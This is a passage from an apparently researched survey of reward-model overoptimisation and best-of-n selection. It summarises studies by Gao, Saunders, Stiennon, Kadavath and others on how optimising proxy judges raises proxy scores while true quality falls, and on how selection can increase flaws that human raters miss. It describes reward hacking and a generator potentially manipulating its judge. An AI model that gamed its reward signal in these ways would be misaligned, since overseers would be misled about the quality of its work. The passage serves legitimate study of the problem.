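These five proxies shared a pretrained model and differed mainly in random details of their fine-tuning, so a mistake they all made would produce no disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used preferences from human annotators instead of simulated labels and found several kinds of exploitation that ensembles did not prevent.

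### Reinforcement learning on the same score

Gao and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning to maximise the same proxy rewards. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that changes the weights in many small steps. Its true reward followed a different formula,

R = d · (α − β · ln d),

with its own values of α and β. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but it predicted results at larger divergences better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

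Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, and its true reward began to fall at a much larger divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post on the same line of research, reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats, the same divergence as best-of-n with n = 60,000, before the true reward began to fall.

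The two methods look much more alike when optimisation is measured by proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a somewhat larger increase in proxy reward to achieve the same true reward as best-of-n. It then reached a higher peak of true reward than best-of-n did with the same flawed judge, even though it looked worse per nat of KL divergence. The experiment used one set of prompts and mostly default training settings, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of the two methods.

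Theory explains part of the difference in KL divergence between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the original generator wrote, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n performs well on graphs of reward against divergence partly because it is nearly optimal at a given divergence.

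### Why nats make a poor common scale

KL divergence counts every change in the distribution of answers, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose an essay has ten places where the generator is equally likely to write "do not" or "don't". If training makes it always write "don't", the divergence rises by 10 · ln 2, or 6.9 nats. This is more than the divergence of best-of-1,000, but the essays are no better. A serious change can also produce a small divergence. The filter in the earlier example removed every text mentioning women, and the divergence was only 0.11 nats.

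Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised. It remains useful within one method, where it gave them smooth curves and fairly consistent peaks. Gui and colleagues add that developers have to estimate a trained model's divergence from samples, and in their experiments the estimates didn't reflect large differences in the length of answers.

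Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for the best-of-n values on the horizontal axis gives only an upper bound, which can be far too high for prompts with few possible answers.

A penalty on KL divergence didn't help much in the 2022 experiment either. It let reinforcement learning reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the true reward at that divergence stayed the same. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The researchers caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

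The exact formula for training is also less certain than the general rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that fine-tune a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Their true reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries. It rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

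### The 2026 re-examination

The 2022 study gave no clear rule for how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the program may use, they find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

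√( min(ln M, K) )

The argument has two parts. The first is a limit that the theory of accurate scores already gives: no method can gain more than σ · √(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The second comes from the data. M comparisons mention at most 2M different answers and, in the researchers' model, reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of answers suits the new prompt, the program can at best find the best of about 2pM candidates. With normally distributed rewards, its gain is therefore at most

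σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM))

The researchers also show how to come close to these limits. With M comparisons, a program can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and rank them all. Taking the square root of M only halves its logarithm, so the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when both budgets are large. A version of the result holds when some labels are wrong.

Their experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the standard, and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The generator was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

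They then fitted a straight line to these peaks against several functions of M. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, ln M for 99.0%, √M for 80.3% and M itself for 57.1%. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(ln M) predicted the peaks significantly better than ln M. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. Returns clearly diminish very quickly, but we can't tell from these data whether √(ln M) or ln M is the right function. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

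In practice, the divergence K should grow in step with ln(pM). For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. Twice as much training data for the judge would justify about twice as many samples. The rule doesn't give a specific n, because p is an idealised quantity that nobody has measured and the theory's upper and lower limits are far apart.

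The new study's results match the 2022 law in three ways. The true reward initially grows like the square root of the divergence, it reaches a higher peak when the proxy is trained on more comparisons, and beyond some point further selection with the same proxy does not increase it.

Beyond that point, the true reward falls without limit in the 2022 formula but levels off in the 2026 formula. Much of this difference arises because Gao and colleagues followed one trained proxy past its peak, while Aouad and colleagues ask how much a program could gain with the best use of the data. Their theoretical proxy gives each answer its average true reward in light of all the comparisons, so optimising it harder can't lower the expected true reward. The theory therefore explains why gains run out, but the decline must come from ways in which real reward models fall short of this ideal.

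The two studies also differ on the role of data. Gao and colleagues found no clean relationship between the amount of data and their α and β, and their proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. The 2026 fit is smooth from 600 comparisons upwards. The newer proxies started from much stronger pretrained models, which may explain why they needed less data, but neither experiment isolates that cause.

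The 2026 experiments fitted the part of the formula that concerns M, but not the part that concerns K. The researchers reweighted the sampled answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning, rather than training a generator, and found the same pattern. Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, whereas a real reward model can learn from one answer how to score a similar one. The parameter p stands in for this ability. The true rewards were not quite normally distributed in the four test prompts that the researchers examined, but the formula still fitted the averages.

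### Limits of the simulation

The standard is also a model, and it makes mistakes. In the riddle example, it scored an answer about potholes higher than "A sponge", so the recorded true reward went up when the program replaced a correct answer with a worse one. This kind of experiment can't detect exploitation of errors that the proxy and the standard share. If both reward long or confident answers more than people would, the graph will show an improvement that human readers would not see.

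This risk is greatest when the two models are similar. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout and warned that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real use. The 2026 study reduces the problem by taking its standard and its proxies from different model families, but it uses no human labels. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

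The numbers from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest because they describe GPT-3 models with small proxies. A peak at a particular n would not carry over to a current generator or judge. Gao and colleagues also expected that their laws might fail for generators that could deliberately manipulate a judge, which theirs could not.

These results are hardest to extend from trained judges to a generator that judges itself. The closest cases are the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy of Coste and colleagues and the 4-billion-parameter proxy of Aouad and colleagues, which started from the same pretrained model as the generator or a close relative. Even these learned to judge from thousands of labels supplied by a larger model. A generator that is only prompted to judge has had no such training, so the rule linking n to the number of comparisons doesn't apply to it. Its errors may also be more harmful,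 because the misconception that produced a wrong answer can make the same model approve it. Researchers could measure the effect with the same design by letting the generator choose among its own answers and grading its choices at each n against an outside standard. The resulting curve would have its own α and β, if it followed the 2022 formula at all.

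## Experiments judged by people

A simulated standard can't reveal errors it shares with the judge, so some researchers have asked people which of the selected answers are better. The most detailed study of a model choosing among its own answers is by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022). It used GPT-3-generation models, so its effect sizes are out of date.

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom but did not mention that the kingdom was inside the video game Minecraft. A summary with a flaw like this can still read well, so only someone who has read the passage carefully will notice it.

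### One set of weights for writing and judging

Saunders and colleagues used a mix of labellers' examples to fine-tune each model to write summaries, find and describe flaws in them, and judge whether critiques were valid. They then used the model as a discriminator by asking it whether a summary had flaws and measuring its probability of answering "yes". Best-of-n returns the summary with the lowest probability.

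The researchers trained one model to both write and critique because they wanted to learn what a model "knows" about its own answers, meaning only which flaws it can detect when asked. If a separate, stronger critic found a flaw, the writer might have lacked the knowledge to avoid it. When the same weights write and critique, a flaw that the model reliably detects must be detectable with information the writer also had.

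For these summaries, people supplied 31,279 training examples of judging whether an answer had flaws, but only 6,235 of writing an answer. Any advantage the model has in judging may come partly from that difference. The results therefore apply to a model trained to judge, and a model that is only prompted to judge could do worse.

### Three ways to measure the same model

Saunders and colleagues compared three quantities:

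- **G, for generator:** the average quality of a single sample.
- **D, for discriminator:** the quality of best-of-n when the discriminator chooses.
- **C, for critique:** the quality of best-of-n when the choice depends on critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether it is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe valid critique wins.

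The difference between D and G is the generator-discriminator gap. The difference between C and G shows how much a person could improve the output using the model's critiques. If D exceeds C, the model can detect flaws that it fails to explain.

The researchers mostly used n = 2. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7, marked whether they were free of flaws, and compared them with single samples. When the single sample is drawn from the same two candidates, a perfect judge would win 75% of comparisons if labellers declared no ties, and 70% if they called one pair in five a tie.

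A judge that chose at random would score 50%. Labellers agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing answers, and a judge that agreed with them equally often would score only 62.5%. A gap of a few percentage points can therefore be a large share of the possible improvement.

Classification accuracy would have been simpler to report, but it depends on how often the answers are flawed. Labellers judged fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries flawless, compared with over 30% of the best model's. A discriminator that called every summary flawed would be right more than 85% of the time on the weakest model and less than 70% on the best, without distinguishing between any two summaries. Best-of-n does not reward such a discriminator, and it does not reward a model merely for recognising hard questions.

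### What labellers preferred

Both the discriminator and the critiques gave better results than a single sample. Both gains may have grown slightly with model size, but the measurements were noisy. When the researchers increased n, the benefit of selecting with the discriminator also appeared slightly larger for more capable models.

The discriminator did better than the critiques, and its advantage stayed about the same across model sizes. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even the larger models had relevant knowledge that their critiques didn't express. They also suggest that the discriminator, which was trained on examples from many labellers, might instead have recognised the style of labellers whose answers often had flaws, without finding any flaw itself.

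With critique-based selection, best-of-4 seemed consistently better than best-of-2, but best-of-8 may have been worse than best-of-4. The gains from this method, unlike the discriminator's, did not appear to grow with model size. The researchers concluded that their critique models were not robust discriminators.

Showing a labeller eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing one, even when the model had picked that one as the best of eight. Neither method appeared to do as well as the discriminator. Replacing the labeller with the model's own estimate of whether a critique was helpful gave roughly similar results to using one human-checked critique, but without the labeller, generating more critiques brought no clear benefit.

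A critique can reach the right verdict on an answer without explaining it usefully. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for grading critiques by whether their verdicts are correct, and gives examples of poor critiques that received high grades. The verdict is enough for a discriminator to choose an answer, but a person who relies on a critique also needs its reasons to be right.

### Four tasks scored by a program

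Summaries have no answer key, so Saunders and colleagues repeated the measurements on four tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques:

| Task | What the model had to do | What a critique had to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Make every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that the answer leaves false |
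| Alphabetising | Put a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answer two multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrong choice and the right one |

The researchers first trained each model on 100,000 problems. They then added 100,000 examples of judging answers, half of which were wrong, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. Each model wrote its own answers, so each size learned from different mistakes, but for the summaries all sizes learned from the same data.

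Selection again did better than a single sample, except where a model could not do the task at all. If a model is right 1% of the time, best-of-2 with even a perfect judge would raise its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The discriminator did better than the critiques on 3-SAT but worse on addition and RACE. An appendix also lists alphabetising among the tasks where the critiques did better. The discriminator's relative advantage may have shrunk with model size on most of the tasks, but it grew on RACE.

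The scoring method favours the critiques. Suppose a model gives 585,887 as the sum of 314,159 and 271,828. The model can claim in a critique that the hundreds digit should be 9, and a program that has the correct answer confirms this. If the model had named the wrong digit, the program would have rejected the critique without penalising the model. The discriminator has to judge the answer without such a check. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the discriminator would also outperform the critiques on the remaining tasks if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this.

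### Fresh answers or revisions

A program that can afford several calls to the model doesn't have to spend them on new answers. It can write one answer and then ask the model to improve it. Saunders and colleagues compared several such methods on summaries, with labellers deciding whether the result beat the original:

- Write eight fresh summaries and let the discriminator choose.
- Write one summary and eight critiques of it, pick the critique that the model considers most helpful, and revise the summary accordingly.
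- Write one summary, revise it directly without a critique, and let the discriminator choose among eight revisions.

In the main comparison, the discriminator could also reject a revision and keep the original summary. Without that option, small models did exceptionally badly when they revised in response to a critique. Even with the option, revision had little or no effect for small models. For larger models, both kinds of revision were clearly better than the original summaries.

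Revising in response to a critique appeared to beat a single direct revision, but only when the program had selected a good critique. That comparison ignores the computation needed to write eight critiques. Writing eight fresh summaries takes roughly as much computation, so it is a fairer comparison, and the critique method was only competitive with it. Choosing among eight direct revisions appeared to work better than either. The researchers therefore doubt that using critiques to improve answers is worth the computation, though the results were too noisy to rank the methods firmly.

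They were mildly surprised that fresh summaries did no better than revised ones, since a revision may have to start from a poor answer. They guess that someone with a large budget should make several fresh attempts and then revise repeatedly.

### Testing a training signal before training

Best-of-n is also an easy way to test a score before using it for reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues point out that training on a discriminator's score makes sense only if answers with better scores really are better. A developer can check this by selecting the best-scoring of a few answers and asking people whether they prefer it to a single sample. If they prefer it less than half the time, the discriminator is doing worse than chance on the generator's answers, and training on its score would probably make the generator worse.

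The same test works for a score based on critiques. The researchers hoped to use critiques to help people supervise work that they can't easily evaluate alone. The possible decline at best-of-8 is an early warning about that plan, and the researchers found it without training a model on the score.

Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, a developer can also compare two judges whose scores are on different scales. The results of reinforcement learning, by contrast, can depend on the size of the rewards.

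But passing the test at a small n is weak evidence that a score will stay reliable when a model is trained to maximize it. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 has a feature that earns an undeserved top score. With best-of-8, such an answer would appear among the samples for fewer than 1% of prompts, so human ratings would barely change. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to produce that feature in every answer.

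### Human ratings as selection gets stronger

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied much stronger selection while still relying on human ratings. A 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. The judges were reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. These reward models started from fine-tuned summarisers, so the smaller one was closely related to the generator, but the generator did not judge its own work.

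Labellers rated the results up to best-of-2,048, which corresponds to about 6.6 nats by the usual formula. The researchers also selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Ratings of these summaries peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than ratings of those selected by any of the reward models, then fell much faster. This happened even though ROUGE had agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, which is better than chance.

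The study also compared how well the generator's own probabilities and trained reward models predicted labellers' choices. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, labellers chose the summary that the model had rated more probable 58.7% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. They agreed with the reward model of the same size on 65.8% of pairs and with the larger reward model on 70.8%. Two labellers agreed with each other on 68.6%, so the larger reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did.

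The clearest decline in human ratings came from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained several generators against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Labellers preferred the summaries from lightly trained generators, but ratings fell as the penalties weakened further, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. By then the summaries were long and odd, although they still gave the gist of the post.

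When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. Reinforcement learning had, however, moved the generator further from its starting point in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found much the same pattern using a simulated standard in place of human judgement. These findings support using best-of-n to preview the results of reinforcement learning, provided that n is large enough to reach similar rewards.

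### Chat replies and research ideas

Google tested selection by a model's own trained judgement in a chat system. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a model with up to 137 billion parameters that learned both to write replies and to predict how people would rate them. It first discarded replies that it predicted might be unsafe, then ranked the rest by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

For example, a bland reply with probabilities of 95%, 20% and 10% would score 3.15, and a livelier one with 85%, 80% and 50% would score 3.85. Ranking by sensibleness alone would have been a poor substitute, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on that measure.

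Because one model both wrote and judged the replies, judging each reply took only a few extra tokens. Crowdworkers rated the resulting system clearly higher than the original model for both quality and safety. However, the developers had also used the model's judgements to pick 800,000 turns of dialogue from 2.5 million and fine-tuned the generator on them. The original model already chose among 16 replies, using their probability and length. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the better judge from that of the extra training.

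A later experiment used a model with no special training as a judge. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left the judge with about 5% of these, or roughly 200 per topic.

The same model then compared the ideas in a five-round Swiss tournament. Each round pairs ideas with similar records, and the winner of each pair gets a point, but the loser isn't eliminated. With 200 ideas, about six would win every round. The researchers had first tested the model on pairs of real conference papers, where it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time.

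Without knowing who had written each idea, 79 experts judged the model's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. The study also included 49 ideas that one of its researchers had picked by hand from the model's output, and only 17 of them were among the 49 the model had picked itself. Si and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet evaluate ideas reliably. The experts never rated a random sample of the model's ideas, so the study doesn't measure how much self-selection improved on a single attempt.

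*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measures whether judges favour their own model's answers more than human raters do. This bias matters less in best-of-n, where all the candidates come from one model, although a judge could still favour the most typical of them. The benchmark also measures preference for longer answers, which could directly affect which candidate is chosen. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) adds that a judge whose errors average out over a whole evaluation may still be poor at selecting individual answers. Neither paper has people rate the answers a model selects from its own samples.

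### Flaws that people miss

Human ratings are themselves a proxy for quality. In a separate experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in summaries. Without suggestions from the model, labellers found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With suggestions, they found flaws in 78% of the same summaries and the average rating fell to 4.9, though some of the extra criticisms were minor.

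For a second test, labellers wrote summaries meant to mislead, each with an intentional flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when the model suggested criticisms.

If a judge learns from labels that miss a certain kind of flaw, selection can make that flaw more common. Suppose 40% of a generator's answers are sound, 30% have an obvious flaw and 30% have a flaw that people never notice. A judge that perfectly imitates people rejects only the answers with the obvious flaw, so the share with the hidden flaw rises from 30% to 43%. The share of sound answers rises from 40% to 57%, but to human raters it appears to rise from 70% to 100%.

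Reward models can also rank outputs differently from people. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the shorter version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while human raters preferred it 76% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even though the forum isn't for asking advice.

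Better answers are also harder for people to compare. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labellers agreed on about 71% of pairs from a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but on only about 60% after reinforcement learning. The second figure has a wide margin of error. Asking several people about each pair helps. In one test, taking the most common verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but extra raters can't correct a mistake they all share. Small differences still require many ratings. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,500.

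Objective tests can catch some of the errors a judge misses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used unit tests to check programs after best-of-16 selection. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, its approval exceeded the unit-test results by 0.59, and when the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, the gap was 0.38. Having the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap only if the judge could solve the task, and it made the gap larger for Qwen3-1.7B.

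## Experiments scored against known answers

Questions with known answers avoid the main weakness of human ratings, because a program can check every answer against the key, however persuasive the answer sounds. In the usual experiment, a model writes several answers to each question and then judges them without seeing the key. The researchers compare the accuracy of the answers it prefers with the average accuracy of all its answers.

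The answer key also shows how much a perfect judge could have gained. Suppose a single sample is right on 40% of questions, at least one of four samples is right on 70%, and the model's own pick is right on 52%. Selection then gains 12 of the 30 available percentage points. Without the 70% figure, we couldn't tell whether a small gain was due to a weak judge or to the four samples usually being all right or all wrong.

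Most answer keys cover only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is marked correct. Answer keys also limit the experiments to tasks such as mathematics, trivia and short programs.

Four studies of this kind used models from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are out of date, though their comparisons between methods may stay valid longer. In the main experiments of all four, the model that generated the answers also judged them, with no special training as a judge.

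### Asking a model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four base models from Anthropic with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, filled in the last word of a passage, did arithmetic, solved GSM8K problems and wrote short programs. The researchers then gave each model the question with one of its own answers and had it choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". They call the probability of "(A) True" P(True), which is the same kind of score as the "yes" probability.

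When the prompt contained no examples from the task itself, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The largest model gave almost every arithmetic answer more than 50%, right or wrong, but its right answers still tended to score higher than its wrong ones. Adding 20 marked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration does little harm to best-of-n, but a rule that accepts every answer above 50% would have accepted nearly all the wrong arithmetic answers.

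Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. The researchers suggest that a model's answers may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Consistent with this explanation, models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, and larger models were better judges, even of their own answers.

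The model judged its answers better when it saw more of its own attempts. For example, one prompt contains a question about whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States and lists five sampled answers: Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. This format helped considerably on tasks with short answers, and less on GSM8K and programming. The model can see from the list how often it gave each answer, so some of the improvement may come from an informal majority vote. Kadavath and colleagues note the resemblance to self-consistency.

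### Declining to answer and choosing a better answer

Kadavath and colleagues also tested keeping only the answers with P(True) above 50%. These answers were right substantially more often than the average sample, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers take this as a sign that, as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to write them.

This tests a system's ability to decline to answer. As in the earlier example of pooled problems, a system can raise its accuracy by discarding answers to hard questions, while best-of-n has to pick a better answer to the same question.

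In another experiment in the same study, the researchers fine-tuned the 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from a trivia question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Given one question it usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the model predicted a higher chance of success for the first about 86% of the time. A system could use this prediction to decide when to say "I don't know". But the prediction is the same for every answer to a question, so best-of-n with this score would be no better than picking at random.

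The accuracy of the trusted answers in the first experiment probably reflects both abilities. Kadavath and colleagues didn't report how often the highest-scoring of several answers to the same question was right, so we can't tell from their results how much selection would have improved accuracy.

### Picking one answer from a short list

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured selection directly. Their experiment has two phases:

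1. The model writes several answers to a question at temperature 0.7. The score of one of them, picked at random, measures generation.
2. The model sees all of its answers in one prompt and chooses the best by number. The score of the chosen answer measures discrimination.

Both phases use the same answers, so neither starts with better ones. The generator-discriminator gap is the second score minus the first. When the model failed to name a valid option, which usually happened less than 5% of the time, the researchers gave it the score of its worst answer.

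They tested 14 models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The tasks were GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, and the open-ended instructions of MT-Bench. The last two have no simple answer key, so fine-tuned models graded TruthfulQA and GPT-4 graded MT-Bench. The table gives some of the models' accuracy on GSM8K and TriviaQA, first for a random answer and then for the model's own choice.

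| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% → 8.6% | 37.1% → 20.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.0% → 46.2% | 53.2% → 56.4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5% → 36.6% | 47.8% → 46.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6% → 35.0% | 45.4% → 43.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3% → 76.4% | 67.1% → 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6% → 94.3% | 79.9% → 80.1% |

Only two of the 55 comparisons, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, showed a statistically significant improvement. On average, having a model choose among its own answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on TriviaQA. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing an answer this way than at writing one.

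This conclusion still allows for a small gap, and I read the results as evidence that capable models made small gains. The average on TriviaQA is negative only because of Llama 2 7B, and the other 13 models gained 0.2 points on average. The strongest models improved slightly on nearly every task. The significance tests may also be too cautious. Llama 2 13B rose from 45.2% to 46.6% on TriviaQA, and the researchers give a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the set has 17,944 questions, so the model got about 250 more of them right. A paired test on that many questions would put the p-value below 0.05, whichever individual answers had changed.

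The researchers tested whether better prompts would help the Llama 2 chat models. Tripling the number of worked examples changed the smallest model's gap on GSM8K from −2.8 points to 0.1, but the middle-sized model's gap went from −5.5 to −6.8. Adding written reasons to the examples made little difference on the two tasks where they tried it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that this result comes from how most language models learn, because predicting each token from the ones before it is closer to writing than to judging. To test this, they ran the experiment on Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, two Google models initially trained largely to restore missing pieces of text. Choosing among its own answers raised Flan-T5-XXL's score from 28.7% to 34.5% on TriviaQA and from 20.1% to 26.1% on TruthfulQA. Flan-UL2 gained between four and five points on each. Both models gained much less on GSM8K. These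 results are consistent with the explanation, but the models also learned from different data, and they warn against drawing a firm conclusion.

A second test suggests that how well the models choose depends on how hard the wrong answers are to reject. When the researchers replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong GSM8K answers by 100, the models chose much better on trivia and somewhat better on GSM8K. They could evidently tell a good answer from an absurd one. Their own mistakes are harder to reject because a model tends to write wrong answers that it finds plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues had also observed.

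### Filtering 128 answers

Song and colleagues had base models from seven families, including Qwen and Llama, write 128 answers to each problem and then judge each answer once. They compared three judging methods: the probability of the word "Correct", written reasoning that ends in a yes or no or a score from 1 to 10, and a knockout tournament.

The researchers kept the answers that passed and measured how much more accurate they were than the full set of 128 answers. This difference, called the generation-verification gap, is the average gain from picking an accepted answer at random. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer instead, so it could do better or worse with the same scores.

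The smallest models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B, gained nothing from selection on GSM8K and MATH with nearly every kind of verdict, even though they could solve some of the problems. Song and colleagues infer that a model needs some minimum ability to follow instructions and reason before it can judge its own work, but one of their tables contains an exception. It gives the gap in percentage points for four Qwen-2 models, and the last column shows the gap when an answer had to pass all three tests.

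| Parameters | Probability of "Correct" | Written yes or no | Written mark | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.11 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.27 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 7.61 |
| 7 billion | 4.66 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 5.46 |
| 72 billion | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 3.65 |

The smallest model gained 3.4 points when the program read its probabilities, and almost nothing when it had to write a review. A model may be unable to explain what is wrong with a solution and still give better solutions a slightly higher probability of being correct. However, probability verdicts were less dependable across model families and sometimes did not help models as large as Qwen-1.5 32B, whereas written reviews always helped medium-sized and large models. The different verdicts on the same answers agreed only weakly, so requiring an answer to pass more than one test usually improved the result.

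All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report them at the pass marks that worked best. The best pass mark was similar for most models, so a developer could find it with a small model and use it for a large one. It might not carry over to a new task, however.

The judgements broke down in two places. For every model, the most common mark was 10 out of 10, which left many answers tied at the top. In the tournaments, later rounds brought smaller gains, and the wrong answers that remained were ones the judge had already failed to reject.

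### A gap that grows with training compute

The 72-billion-parameter model has the smallest gap in the table for probability verdicts, which might suggest that it was the worst judge. But it also made fewer mistakes for selection to remove, and its remaining mistakes were probably harder to spot. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible on that prompt, and averages the results:

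relative gap = average of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If filtering raises one model's accuracy on a problem from 40% to 52% and another's from 90% to 93%, the absolute gains are 12 and 3 points. The relative gain, which is the share of errors removed, is 0.20 for the first model and 0.30 for the second.

With written marks, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. The researchers conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that amount, at a different rate for each model family. They found no such pattern in the absolute gap. Selection may remove a larger share of a more capable model's errors and still gain fewer points, because there are fewer errors to remove.

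The pattern didn't hold for the trivia and Sudoku tests described earlier. Llama 3.1 70B and the largest Qwen models improved on Sudoku, but smaller models didn't. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data contained examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku.

### Filtering, training and filtering again

If a model's verdicts can improve its answers, a developer might repeatedly train the model on the answers it accepts. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K. In each round, a model wrote answers, judged them with a written yes or no, and was trained on those it accepted.

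Accuracy rose at first, but within two or three rounds the gap had fallen almost to zero. The larger models stopped improving about as quickly as the smaller ones. When the researchers tried probability verdicts on the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly vanished after a single round. Results on MATH were similar. We would expect this if training transfers the judge's preferences to the generator, because once the model mostly writes answers that it would accept, its verdicts no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

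After the first round, the two smaller models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had learned from. The extra gain came from formatting. Before training, some correct solutions lost marks because they didn't present the final answer in the required form, and training fixed this. If the experiment had measured only accuracy before and after training, the whole increase would have looked like better judgement.

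Training also reduced the variety of answers. For small k, the share of problems with at least one right answer among k samples rose with each round, but for large k it fell. Suppose, for example, that a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training moves these figures to 100% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, but the chance of finding a right answer to the second problem in 20 samples falls from 88% to zero. The researchers suggest that the model failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so training on its own judgements removed them. Later attempts at selection, even with a better judge, would then have fewer correct answers to find.

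### Two hundred answers with fifty checks each

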